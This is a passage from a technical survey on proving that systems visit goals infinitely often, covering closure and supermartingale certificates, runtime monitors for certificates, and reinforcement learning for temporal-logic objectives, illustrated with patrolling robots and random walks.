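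The number of samples is another difficulty. The two-room model needs 20 × 20 = 400 cells, which give 160,000 pairs. A four-room model with the same cell width would need 160,000 cells, which would give 25.6 billion pairs.

### Why infinitely many visits are harder

All these certificates prove that something happens only finitely often. We can't prove recurrence directly by requiring a value to fall from one state to another whenever both are outside the goal and the second is reachable from the first, because no patrol could satisfy this. The working robot goes from cell 5 to cell 3 and later, after visiting C, from cell 3 to cell 5, so the value would have to fall in both directions. The requirement applies to the pair (3, 5) despite the visit to C because the pair contains only the start and end states.

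The violation automaton avoids the problem because a visit to C ends the guess "no more C". But the deterministic automata used in controller design can require recurrence directly. Murali and colleagues work in this setting in *Control Closure Certificates*, where they search for a controller and its certificate together.

The first condition comes from earlier work by Wang and colleagues on neural controllers. It requires T to be bounded and T(x₀, y) to rise by at least ξ on every step from a state outside the goal. This is a ranking argument in which the function rises instead of falling, and it compares only consecutive states. The pairs supply an invariant, but the proof can no longer be split among several ranking functions.

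The condition also fails on some correct systems. Murali and colleagues prove this with a program that behaves exactly like the growing-gap system. To satisfy the condition, T(x₀, y) would have to rise by at least kξ before the k-th visit, so no bounded T works, just as no bounded ranking function works for that system.

One repair uses a separate ranking function that is bounded only from below, like the countdown r. Another keeps the function bounded but lets the size of the fall vary from one gap between visits to the next. The paper's first version of the second repair makes the fall depend on a future visit. As printed, however, it requires a fall between any two later states outside the goal, even if a visit separates them, so no system that keeps leaving its goal can satisfy it.

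Their next version adds a counter j to the state, which rises by one after each visit. The certificate then compares only states with the same count:

1. T covers every pair of states, with their counts, in which the second is reachable from the first.
2. For each count j there is a fixed ξⱼ > 0.
3. If z and z′ are outside the goal, have the same count j, and z′ is reachable from z, a function W must be lower at z′ than at z by at least ξⱼ.
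4. For each j, W is bounded from below.

Two states with the same count have no visit between them, so the robot's trips from cell 5 to 3 and from 3 to 5 no longer conflict. If a run stopped visiting the goal, its count would stay at some j and W would fall by ξⱼ forever, which is impossible.

For the growing-gap system, the count is j = k − 1, and we can use W = r/k, which never exceeds 1. During the k-th countdown, W falls by 1/k at each step, so ξⱼ = 1/(j + 1) works. These decreases get smaller from gap to gap, which is allowed because each count has its own ξⱼ. We can again use several rankings together, since for each j we need to show that only finitely many states outside the goal have that count.

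The counter j still has no upper limit, so for automated search Murali and colleagues stop at a maximum count and reuse that count's ranking function for all later visits. This works only if the next visit makes no new states reachable. The working robot needs a maximum of only 1, because it passes through cells 0 to 4 before its first visit to C and through all six cells between each visit and the next. The growing-gap system reaches new states after every visit, so no maximum works for it. The version for automated search therefore doesn't cover the kind of system that motivated the counter.

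The experiments don't test the counter either. They use a model of wind-driven oscillations in an overhead line, with a controller that keeps the displacement small. The search found cubic certificates. But the system can stay in the region it must visit infinitely often, and the printed certificates don't depend on the count. A patrol would be a harder test because it has to leave each goal and return.

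### Several functions, and the cost of pairs

Instead of raising the degree of the polynomial when a search for one closure certificate fails, Oumer and colleagues use several functions T₁, …, Tₖ together in their vector certificates. All of them must be at least 0 on single steps. When coverage passes backwards, each function may draw on the others. For every x that can step to x′,

Tᵢ(x, y) ≥ aᵢ₁T₁(x′, y) + … + aᵢₖTₖ(x′, y),

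where the numbers aᵢⱼ are fixed in advance and none is negative. Between two accepting visits, only one of the functions has to fall. This is where pairs help. If the system must leave two regions for good, one function can count down the visits to the first and another those to the second. With functions of single states, all of them have to fall on every visit, for the reason that the shuttling robot illustrates.

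In one small example, a system jumps from 0 to 2 to 4 and must avoid 1 and 3. A solver confirmed that no single quadratic closure certificate exists under the conditions used in the search, but two quadratics together were enough. The larger experiments compared these certificates with functions of single states. Each table entry gives the lowest polynomial degree that worked and the computing time.

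| System | Requirement | Functions of single states | One function of pairs | Several functions of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rotation, 2 variables | avoid two regions | degree 5, 25 s | degree 5, 48 s | degree 3, 19 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator, 2 variables | avoid three regions | degree 5, 69 s | degree 5, 1,263 s | degree 4, 119 s |
| Linked oscillators, 3 variables | visit two regions only finitely often | degree 3, 50 s | none found up to degree 4 | degree 3, 391 s |
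| Predators and prey, 4 variables | visit two regions, then settle in a third | degree 5, 210 s | none found up to degree 4 | degree 3, 3,003 s |

The single-state certificates in the first two rows are barrier certificates, and those in the last two are pairs of ranking functions for the violations. Using several functions of pairs solved two problems on which the search for one function failed, and it was more than ten times as fast on the Van der Pol oscillator. But functions of single states also solved all four problems, and they were the fastest on three of them. On the predator–prey model they were about 14 times as fast. So none of the systems tested can be handled only with pairs.

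Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates*, combine functions in another way. The first function covers pairs of states one step apart, and each later function must cover the previous function's pairs extended backwards by one step. Only the last function must also cover its own pairs extended this way. The early functions can then describe short stretches of a run without also describing long ones, which may allow all the functions to be simpler.

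In all these methods, using pairs doubles the number of variables. A cubic polynomial in the four variables of the predator–prey model has 35 coefficients, while one in the eight variables of a pair has 165. Even a polynomial of degree 5 in the four original variables has only 126. The search also needs a separate polynomial for each pair of automaton states, rather than for each state. The condition on falls involves three system states at once, the initial state and those at two visits. The larger search is worthwhile when pairs greatly lower the required degree, or when simple rankings for separate parts of the system are easy to find and a single ranking for the whole is not.

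## Visiting infinitely often with probability one

The certificates so far cover every possible run, so a single run that waits in cell 3 forever rules them out. That standard may be stricter than necessary if chance decides how long the robot waits. Suppose that at each step in cell 3 the faulty robot waits with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves on, independently of everything before. It then waits at least n times in a given round with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it waits forever in that round with probability 0. Because the rounds can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, the probability that it waits forever in any of them is also 0. The robot therefore visits C infinitely often with probability one, or "almost surely", although a run that waits forever exists.

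The exact probability of waiting makes no difference, provided it is below 1. A robot that waits with probability 0.999 spends an average of 1,000 steps per round in cell 3, but it still almost surely visits C infinitely often. In any finite system with fixed probabilities, a run almost surely ends up in a group of states that it never leaves, and it then visits every state in the group infinitely often. The system therefore satisfies GF C almost surely exactly when every such group that it can reach contains a state with C. To check this, we only need to know which steps have a positive probability.

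When recurrence holds only almost surely, even a finite system need not have a fixed limit on the gaps between visits. The robot that waits with probability 1/2 averages seven steps per round, but for any T, each round has a 1/2ᵀ chance of including at least T waits. Over infinitely many rounds, this almost surely happens at some point, so the robot almost surely violates bounded return for every T.

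### Small permanent risks

Unlike a wait, a motor burnout is permanent. Suppose the robot whose motor can burn out in cell 3 survives each round with probability 0.999. It completes 100 rounds with probability 0.90, so a test of that length would usually reveal no fault. But it completes 1,000 rounds with probability 0.37 and 10,000 rounds with probability 0.00005, and it patrols forever with probability 0.

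Endless success is possible if the risk falls fast enough. Let round n fail with probability 1/(n + 1)², so that the first round fails with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, and so on. The robot survives round n with probability n(n + 2)/(n + 1)². When we multiply these factors for the first N rounds, most terms cancel and leave

(N + 2) / (2(N + 1)),

which tends to 1/2. This robot patrols forever with probability 1/2.

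Even if the risk of failure falls each round, the robot may still fail eventually with probability 1. If round n fails with probability 1/(n + 1), the robot survives N rounds with probability 1/(N + 1), which tends to 0. When rounds are independent and their risks are all below 1, the robot has a positive probability of succeeding forever exactly when the sum of the risks is finite. The state must also record the round number, or something like it, because a system with finitely many states and fixed probabilities cannot keep lowering its risk forever.

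### Finitely often, infinitely often, and pairs of the two

For a set of states Q, let Inf(Q) be the event that a run visits Q infinitely often, and Fin(Q) the event that it visits Q only finitely often. A Streett pair (P, Q) requires

Fin(P) ∪ Inf(Q),

which means that if the run visits P infinitely often, it also visits Q infinitely often. The earlier requirement GF open → GF C is the pair in which P contains the states with the door open and Q those with the robot at C. For plain recurrence, P is the set of all states. For persistence, Q is empty. A deterministic automaton with a list of such pairs can express any LTL requirement, and because it makes no choices, its product with a random system is also a random system.

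If each pair holds almost surely, then all of them hold together almost surely, so we can prove the three parts of the patrol separately. This isn't true for lower probabilities. If the robot visits each of A, B and C infinitely often with probability 0.9, the probability that it visits all three infinitely often may be as low as 0.7.

### Orey's theorem

Suppose that from every state in P, the system has at least a 1 per cent chance of visiting Q at some later time. Then, by Orey's theorem, Fin(P) ∪ Inf(Q) holds with probability one. Any positive lower bound can replace 1 per cent, but the same bound must hold for every state in P.

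The proof tracks the probability, given the current state, that the run will visit Q again. This probability almost surely tends to 1 on runs that visit Q infinitely often and to 0 on all others. If a run visits P infinitely often, the probability is at least 1 per cent infinitely often, so it cannot tend to 0. It therefore tends to 1, and the run visits Q infinitely often.

An agent can have a positive chance of reaching a sub-goal from every state and still visit it only finitely often, if those chances have no common positive minimum. Consider a walk on the whole numbers that moves up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49, except that it always moves from 0 to 1. From x it reaches 0 with probability (49/51)ˣ, which is positive for every x but shrinks towards 0 as x grows. After each visit to 0, the walk has a 2/51 chance of never returning, so it almost surely visits 0 only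 finitely many times, with an average of 25.5 visits.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the converse of the theorem is false even for finite systems. In its example, the system starts by taking one of two branches at random. It then either alternates between s₁ and s₂ forever, or passes through s₃ once and stays in s₄. Let P contain s₁ and s₃, and let Q contain only s₂. Every run satisfies the pair, because it either visits s₂ infinitely often or visits P just once. But the system cannot get from s₃ to s₂, so the theorem does not apply.

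They repair the argument by adding s₄ to Q. The theorem then applies, since s₃ leads to s₄. This is harmless because a run that has reached s₄ never visits P again. The same idea works even if the system can leave the added states, as long as the probability that P never recurs after each visit to them is at least some fixed positive number.

### The Lending Casino

The paper's main example, the Lending Casino, is an infinite system that needs this idea. A casino gives a gambler $1 and tosses a coin repeatedly, and each toss raises or lowers the gambler's wealth by $1. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent (has wealth of 0 or more). The casino lends without limit to a gambler in debt, but the coin is then biased so that the gambler wins with probability (1 − ε)/2 for some ε > 0. The casino wants to know whether the gambler will eventually be in debt forever. In the notation above,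 it wants Fin(solvent) to have probability one.

The gambler goes into debt with probability one, because a fair random walk on the integers visits every integer with probability one, but the average time this takes is infinite. For a gambler who starts with $1, the probability of still being solvent is 0.16 after 100 tosses, 0.016 after 10,000 and 0.0016 after a million. These probabilities tend to 0 so slowly that rare, very long games make the average infinite.

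A gambler who owes $d eventually gets back to 0 with probability ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))ᵈ. With ε = 0.1 and a debt of $1, this is 0.82, so a gambler who has just fallen into debt returns to solvency 4.5 times on average, and almost surely only finitely many times. The answer to the casino's question is therefore yes, although the time until the gambler's last solvent moment has no finite average.

### Certificates whose value falls on average

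A ranking function must fall on every step outside the goal. For a random system, we can require only that its average over the possible next states be lower. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, gave the first certificate of this kind for all the requirements that automata on infinite words can express. A Streett supermartingale for a pair (P, Q) is a function V ≥ 0 on states, with constants ε > 0 and M > 0, that meets three conditions:

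- From a state s in P but not in Q, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(s) − ε.
- From a state s in Q, it is at most V(s) + M.
- From any other state s, it is at most V(s).

The conditions need to hold only on an invariant that contains the initial state and that no step leaves with positive probability.

For recurrence, P is the set of all states, so V must fall on average everywhere outside Q. Kura and Unno (2025) note in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* that recurrence certificates published in 2016 are this special case. For the robot that waits with probability 1/2, V can be the expected number of steps to C.

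| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Expected V after one step | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

In cell 3, waiting leaves V at 2 and moving lowers it to 0, so its average after one step is 1. V falls by 1 on average everywhere except at C, where it rises by 6.

Recurrence follows much as it does from a ranking function. From a state with value v, the expected number of steps before the next visit is at most v/ε. Because this expectation is finite, the next visit occurs with probability one. For a general pair, the same reasoning bounds the expected number of visits to P before the next visit to Q.

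The limit M comes from a convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund, which Abate, Giacobbe and Roy used to derive their result. It excludes the system whose gaps keep growing. Before its k-th visit, that system has taken about k²/2 steps on which V must fall by ε, but V can have risen by M only k − 1 times, so V would be negative for large k. The short proof above doesn't use M, and Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) leave it out of the definition in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*. Without M, the countdown r is a valid certificate for the growing-gap system.

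General pairs can prove requirements that recurrence and persistence cannot prove separately. In an example from the 2024 paper, a counter x starts at 0. With probability 1/2 it counts up through 1, 2, 3, …, and otherwise it goes down through the odd numbers −1, −3, −5, …. The requirement is that x be even infinitely often or negative from some point on. Each condition holds with probability only 1/2, but at least one holds almost surely. In the pair, P contains the numbers from 0 upwards and Q the even numbers. V is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones. It falls at every positive odd number and stays at 1 while x goes down through the negative numbers, where V need not fall.

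A solver can search for V, the invariant and the settings of a controller together. In one task, x starts at 100, and each step multiplies it by a number κ and adds random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The controller must bring x into the range from −1 to 1 and keep it there, without letting it go below −1 first. The setting κ = 0.5 works, with V = x + 1 until x is below 1 and V = 0 afterwards. If the functions are piecewise linear and the controller and an invariant are given, the search for V is a linear program.

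### Probabilities below one

The robot whose risk falls as 1/(n + 1)² patrols forever with probability 1/2, so it cannot have a certificate for almost-sure recurrence. Two papers from 2025 handle such cases by using one function to put an upper bound on the probability that the system ever leaves a set I, and another to prove that a run satisfies the requirement almost surely if it stays in I.

The first function, V₀ ≥ 0, must not rise on average from any state in I, and it must be at least 1 outside I. The probability of ever leaving I is then at most the initial value of V₀. For the robot, let I contain the states in which the motor still works. Let V₀ be 1/(n + 1) during round n, and 1 once the motor has burnt out. The average after round n is

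1/(n + 1)² · 1 + (1 − 1/(n + 1)²) · 1/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 1),

so V₀ doesn't rise. It starts at 1/2, which proves that the robot keeps working forever with probability at least 1/2. While it works, the number of steps to C serves as the second function. V₀ also gives the risk that remains later. A robot that has survived 99 rounds is in round 100 and will fail at some point with probability only 1/101.

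Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, proved that a suitable set I exists for every requirement that does not depend on any finite beginning of the run. Such requirements include all Streett pairs. In a finite system, the probability of staying in I can equal the probability that the run meets the requirement. In other systems, the two probabilities can be as close as we like.

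Their example is a walk that moves up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49, and stays at 0 once it reaches it. From 10, it reaches 0 with probability (49/51)¹⁰, about 0.6703. The set I contains the numbers below some limit y. The certificate proves a probability of 0.62 with y = 50, 0.66 with y = 100, and 0.6702 with y = 200. The second function is y − x, which falls by 0.02 per step on average because the walk drifts upwards. This proves that the walk cannot stay strictly between 0 and y forever.

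To find an upper bound on a probability, they apply the method to the opposite requirement. For a walk that starts at 50 and must eventually stay at 100 or more without first going below 10, they found a probability between 0.80 and 0.81.

Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-Regular Verification and Control*, make the same split but use limit-deterministic automata. This also requires choosing the automaton's moves, and a poor choice weakens the result. For example, an automaton for "a holds from some point on" accepts only if it makes a move marking that this point has come. If that move is never chosen, the method proves only that the probability is at least 0, even if the true probability is 1.

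The running example is a walk that starts between 2 and 3, adds a random number between −2 and 1 at each step, and stops if it exceeds 100. It must be at 0 or below infinitely often. The function V₀ = e^{1.5(x − 100)}, where x is the walk's position, falls on average and is at least 1 when x exceeds 100, so the walk fails with probability below 10⁻⁶³. This example hardly tests recurrence, because the walk drifts down by an average of 0.5 per step. In almost every successful run, it eventually stays below 0 and no longer has to return. The paper's experiments also use random walks.

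### Complete rules through absorbing regions

All the certificates with a fixed average fall ε prove that the expected time to the next visit is finite, so they cannot prove a requirement for which that time is infinite. The Lending Casino is one such case, but the problem also arises for plain recurrence. For example, a robot in an endless corridor steps left or right with equal probability, and its charger is at position 0. The robot returns to the charger infinitely often with probability one, but the average time between visits is infinite.

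Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues removed this limitation in 2026. For a pair (P, Q), their method uses an invariant set I, which the system may leave with some probability, and an absorbing region J inside I but outside P. There are two conditions:

1. From every state in J, the probability of ever returning to P is at most some fixed number below 1.
2. From every state in I, the system almost surely reaches Q, reaches J or leaves I.

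The probability that the pair holds is then at least the probability that the system stays in I forever. If a run stays in I and visits P infinitely often, then by the second condition it almost surely also visits Q or J infinitely often. But after each visit to J, there is at least a fixed positive chance that the run never visits P again, so the probability of returning from J to P infinitely often is 0. The run therefore almost surely visits Q infinitely often.

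For the casino, P contains the solvent states, Q is empty, J contains all debt states, and I contains every state. The probability of returning from debt is at most (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), and the fair coin almost surely leads to debt. For recurrence, P contains every state, so J must be empty and only the second condition remains.

The method reduces a requirement about endless behaviour to questions about reaching a set with probability one, and it can use any complete rule for answering them. One such rule, already known, uses a function W that is 0 on the target set and positive elsewhere in I. W must not rise on average, though it need not fall on average. From a state where W = r, it must fall by at least d(r) with probability at least p(r), where d and p are positive and neither increases as r grows.

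For the corridor, W is the distance to the charger. For the casino, it is the gambler's wealth plus 1, or 0 if the gambler is in debt. In both cases, each step lowers W by 1 with probability 1/2. To see why this is enough, pick a high limit H. Because W does not rise on average, the probability that it ever exceeds H is at most its initial value divided by H. While W stays below H, there is always some fixed chance that a series of falls takes it to 0, so the probability that it stays between 0 and H forever is 0. As H grows, the probability of exceeding H shrinks to 0, so W reaches 0 with probability one.

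The resulting rules are complete for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …, such as programs with whole-number variables. If a requirement holds almost surely, a certificate exists, and if it holds with some lower probability p, certificates can prove values as close to p as we like. When states include real numbers, such as positions and speeds, the reduction to absorbing regions still works, but nobody has found a complete rule for reaching a set almost surely. It is also unknown whether the reduction extends to systems in which some choices are not random.

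"Complete" here means that the functions exist, but a computer may be unable to find them or write them down. For example, the completeness proof takes J to be the set of states outside P from which the system returns to P with probability at most 1/2, and finding this set may be as hard as answering the original question. Kura and Unno had already given complete rules, but their certificates assign a probability distribution to each state, which makes an automated search difficult. The newer rules use ordinary numbers, so existing search methods may be adaptable to them, but no one has yet adapted them.

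### Monitoring the certificate during a run

A certificate's guarantee applies to the real robot only if the model is accurate. The robot may wait more often than the model assumes, and no finite observation can show whether it will visit C infinitely often. But the certificate also specifies how much V must fall on average at each step, and a finite run can provide evidence that this condition is violated. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) built monitors on this principle in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*.

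A single step is weak evidence, because V may rise by chance even when the certificate is valid. The monitor accumulates evidence over many steps by betting imaginary money against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, sets the fraction of its wealth to stake. After the step, it calculates a score from the change in V minus the change that the certificate allows on average, scaled so that the score is never below −1. The stake gains or loses in proportion to this score. If the certificate is valid, the expected score is at most 0.

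On the ring, the certificate in the table requires V to fall by 1 on average in cell 3. A wait leaves V unchanged and scores +1, while a move lowers V by 2 and scores −1. If the monitor always stakes half its wealth there, a wait multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and a move multiplies it by 0.5. The bet is fair if the robot waits with probability 1/2. If the robot gets stuck on its first visit to cell 3, the monitor's wealth passes 20 after eight waits.

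The alarm threshold follows from Ville's inequality. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below 0 and never rises on average ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With a threshold of 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent over an infinite run. A simple time-out gives no such guarantee. A monitor that raised an alarm after any eight waits in a row would have a 1 in 256 chance of a false alarm in every round, and would almost surely raise one eventually.

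The guarantee makes later faults harder to detect. After 50 ordinary rounds with one wait each, the wealth on the ring would fall to about 0.0000006, and a stuck robot would have to wait 43 times before triggering the alarm. The monitors reduce this problem by reserving part of their initial wealth to open new accounts from time to time.

In the paper's example, a robot starts 10 units from its target and stops once it is within 1 unit. At each step it moves 0.01 units forward or slips back 0.01 units. On flat ground it slips with probability 1/4, so its distance to the target falls by 0.005 per step on average and serves as the certificate. A hill between positions 7 and 3 raises the probability of slipping, by up to *a* at its steepest point, position 5. The score is 3/4 for a slip and −1/4 for a forward step, so it averages 0 on flat ground and *a* at position 5.

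An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, but the property may still hold. With a = 0.1, the certificate's condition fails on the hill, but the robot still moves forwards on average everywhere and will arrive with probability one. With a = 0.5, it slides backwards on average near the top. It will still get over the hill with probability one, but this takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps on average, so the alarm is useful even though the property holds. With a = 0.75, it always slips at position 5 and never arrives.

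The monitor detects larger violations sooner. If the expected score is at least c at every step, the number of steps needed for a reliable alarm grows in proportion to 1/c². With the threshold at 20, the paper's formula guarantees an alarm with 95 per cent probability within about 4,800 steps for c = 0.1 and about 480,000 steps for c = 0.01. These figures assume that the bettor still has the full initial wealth and has chosen a stake to suit c.

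The real c is unknown and may vary, so the monitors set their stakes by predicting the next score from past ones. Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of weighting past scores: equally, by recency, and by how close the earlier state is to the current one. The table gives the percentage of runs with an alarm after the researchers had changed the system's behaviour.

| Test systems | Settings | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
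|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic examples | 18 | 62.2 | 77.0 | 79.6 |
| Control systems | 18 | 29.7 | 28.2 | 83.8 |
| Trained neural controllers | 48 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 43.1 |

Weighting nearby states helps when the condition fails in only one part of the state space, as it does on the hill. An overall average dilutes the evidence with scores from places where the certificate is still valid. In a model of a heated building that lost 8 per cent of its heating, the monitor that used nearby states raised an alarm in all 50 runs, and the other two monitors raised none.

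All three monitors often missed weak violations. When a controller applied 5 per cent less force than intended, the condition failed at every step, with an average score of about 0.01. Even so, each monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the 50 runs. At 20 per cent less force, the average score was about 0.04, and all three monitors raised an alarm in every run.

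## What rewards and finite tests can tell about a trained agent

Certificates and monitors are used to check a controller, and reinforcement learning is a common way to produce one. The agent observes the state, chooses an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, which training changes to raise the expected total reward. That total could be infinite over an endless run, so most methods multiply a reward at time t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at time 20 then counts as 0.12 if γ = 0.9 and as 0.82 if γ = 0.99.

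### A reward for every visit

To train an agent to visit C infinitely often, one might give it a reward of 1 for each visit. Suppose one policy visits C at its first five steps and never again, while another visits C at times 0, 10, 20 and so on forever. Only the second policy satisfies GF C.

| Discount factor | Five visits, then none | A visit every tenth step, forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 1.54 |
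| 0.99 | 4.90 | 10.46 |

With γ = 0.9, training favours the policy that stops. When visits are ten steps apart, the second policy becomes the better one above about γ = 0.977, but this threshold depends on the gap. If visits can come only every hundredth step, the second policy earns 1.58 with γ = 0.99, again less than the policy that stops. For any fixed γ, a long enough gap reduces the value of endless visiting almost to 1, the reward for the first visit. The right discount factor therefore depends on how far apart the visits have to be, which is unknown until the agent has explored its environment.

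Moving γ closer to 1 doesn't always help. Suppose a third policy takes a shortcut where the robot gets stuck forever with probability 0.4, and otherwise reaches C at once and parks there. It earns 60 on average with γ = 0.99 and 600 with γ = 0.999, while the policy that visits C every tenth step earns 10.46 and 100.45. The shortcut policy satisfies GF C with probability only 0.6, but it earns nearly six times as much in both cases because it visits C at every step unless the robot gets stuck.

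### Rewarding rounds, and discounting only at visits

For a patrol, the reward also has to match the whole task. If the robot earns 1 whenever it is at a sub-goal, it earns 1 per step by parking at A but only 1 every two steps by going round the ring. Rewarding the accepting pairs of the product removes the incentive to park, because the automaton enters state d only at the end of a round. The agent must then observe the automaton's state too, because in cell 1 the right direction for a robot that can turn round depends on whether A or B is due.

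Some requirements need a nondeterministic automaton. The usual method turns each nondeterministic choice into an extra action that changes the automaton's state while the robot stays where it is. Abate and colleagues, who trained an agent called SemLTL, point out that this does not lower the probability of success if the limit-deterministic automaton comes from a suitable translation. SemLTL earned a reward of 1 for each accepting visit, and the team acknowledges that discounting biases this objective. No reward of this kind works for Rabin conditions.

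The bias against long gaps disappears if the discount is applied only at visits. The agent earns 1 − λ for its first accepting visit, (1 − λ)λ for its second, (1 − λ)λ² for its third, and nothing at other steps. A run with k visits then earns 1 − λᵏ in total, and a run with infinitely many earns 1. With λ = 0.9, the policy that stops after five visits earns 0.41, while a policy that keeps visiting forever earns 1, however long the gaps. The shortcut earns 0.6 on average, its probability of success.

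In general, a policy's expected total is the probability that it visits infinitely often, plus a contribution from runs that eventually stop visiting. This contribution shrinks to 0 as λ approaches 1. In a finite product, we only need to compare the finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same pair. So there is some λ below 1 beyond which the policy that earns most is also the most likely to satisfy the requirement. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) reports that the designers of two earlier methods had proved that such critical settings exist. But the settings depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

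A visit counter has the same difficulty. The state records the number of accepting visits, up to some limit K, and the agent gets a reward of 1 on the K-th visit. Training then maximises the probability of at least K visits. In a finite system, the highest achievable probability of at least K visits falls towards that of infinitely many visits as K grows, but how large K must be depends on the environment.

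For example, the robot whose motor burns out with probability 0.001 in each round patrols forever with probability 0. Another robot fails to start with probability 0.1 but otherwise patrols forever, so its probability of patrolling forever is 0.9.

| Reward scheme | Robot that burns out | Robot that may not start |
|---|---|---|
| Discount at visits, λ = 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| Discount at visits, λ = 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
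| Counter, K = 100 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| Counter, K = 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.900 |

Both λ = 0.99 and K = 100 favour the robot that is certain to break down. If the burnout rate were one in a million, λ = 0.999 and K = 1,000 would also favour that robot. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* similarly criticises existing methods with optimality guarantees because it is unclear how to choose their key parameters in practice and because they need a great many samples.

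Discounting only at visits also means that delay carries no penalty. Suppose an agent in cell 3 can either wait or move on to cell 4. Waiting leaves it in cell 3, so with correct estimates the two actions have equal value. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of waiting will wait at every step and never reach C. Discounting the other steps slightly makes moving on the better choice, but the discount must be very small, or policies with long gaps between visits are penalised again.

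### What finitely many samples can guarantee

Yang and colleagues proved that when an agent learns the transition probabilities from experience, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to give a general guarantee for GF C.

The standard of success is "probably approximately correct", from learning theory. For any ε and δ, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. An algorithm can meet this standard for an LTL formula in every finite environment if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that there is a number H such that the first H steps of any run settle whether it satisfies the formula.

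The formula X X B is finitary, but GF C, F C and G p are not. A monitor can detect every violation of bounded return, but bounded return isn't finitary either, because a robot that has met its deadline for a million steps may still miss the next one. "The robot returns to C every six steps for the first 1,000 steps" is finitary.

The proof uses pairs of nearly identical environments. Imagine a robot in a room with two levers:

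- In the first environment, each pull of the left lever lets the robot out onto the ring with probability p, where it visits C forever. Each pull of the right lever drops it into a pit with probability p, where it stays forever.
- In the second environment, the levers are the other way round.
- In both, nothing happens with probability 1 − p.

In each environment, the best policy always pulls the correct lever and succeeds with probability 1. However, the agent's observations are the same in both environments until a pull has an effect. Any policy must eventually leave the room, and the lever that releases it succeeds in exactly one of the two environments. The policy's probabilities of success in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so they cannot both be above 1/2.

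If the agent has seen no effect, it will therefore choose a bad policy with probability at least 1/2 in one of the environments. After N samples, the probability of having seen no effect is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the probability of failure at or below δ, the algorithm needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is 22 samples if p = 0.1, about 2,300 if p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The numbers of states and actions are the same in all three cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can give a sufficient number of samples. The bound holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state without having to reach that state first.

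Another version of the construction suits recurrence even better. The robot starts on a ring where it already visits C in every round. In each round, with small probability p, it moves permanently to another ring, and its choice of lever determines whether that ring contains C. Until it moves, the robot patrols perfectly in every sample. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary, using a run that satisfies the formula but could become a violation after any number of loops, or one that violates it but could come to satisfy it.

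They also tested existing algorithms on the room with two levers, using up to 100,000 samples and values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy in 90 per cent of attempts rose steeply as p fell.

The theorem implies that no number of samples chosen without knowing the environment is guaranteed to be enough to learn a good policy. An agent may still learn one in a particular environment.

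### What extra knowledge or a weaker goal can buy

Knowing which transitions are possible solves the lever problem, because it shows which lever leads to the ring. More generally, recurrence with probability one in a finite system depends only on which transitions are possible. A planner that knows all of them can therefore find a policy that achieves such recurrence, if one exists, without any samples.

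An agent can learn which transitions are possible if it has a lower bound on their probabilities. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.001, then 2,995 tries of that action reveal any given outcome with a probability of at least 95 per cent. An outcome that never appears in those tries is probably impossible. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm that gives a guarantee if the user supplies such a bound. Another algorithm from that year requires the time the environment takes to reach a steady state. Someone has to know these numbers, and an optimistic guess invalidates the guarantee.

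The alternative is to accept a weaker guarantee. One algorithm for reaching a goal stops after a set time and reports a policy and a bound on how far it might be from the best one. That bound may be as large as 1, in which case it guarantees nothing.

Ordinary discounted reward is another weaker goal, and it does allow guarantees from finitely many samples. With γ = 0.99 and at most 1 reward per step, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds less than 0.005 to the discounted total, so the agent can ignore it. Recurrence depends entirely on what happens after any such cut-off. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the adjusted rewards, with their parameters fixed, allow similar guarantees. Even if they do, the guarantees would apply to the reward, and would cover recurrence only if the parameters suit the environment.

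### Agents that follow temporal-logic instructions

Researchers have nevertheless trained agents that follow LTL instructions they have never seen, including instructions without an end. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, trained an agent called GenZ-LTL that deals with each sub-goal separately:

1. It translates the instruction into a Büchi automaton and finds paths that lead to an accepting loop.
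2. From the current automaton state, it extracts one thing to reach and a set of things to avoid.
3. Where the sensors allow it, it merges their readings into two signals, one for what to reach and one for what to avoid. "Reach blue and avoid green" then looks the same to the policy as "reach green and avoid blue".
4. The policy pursues the sub-goal. Training treats avoidance as a hard constraint instead of a penalty to trade against progress.
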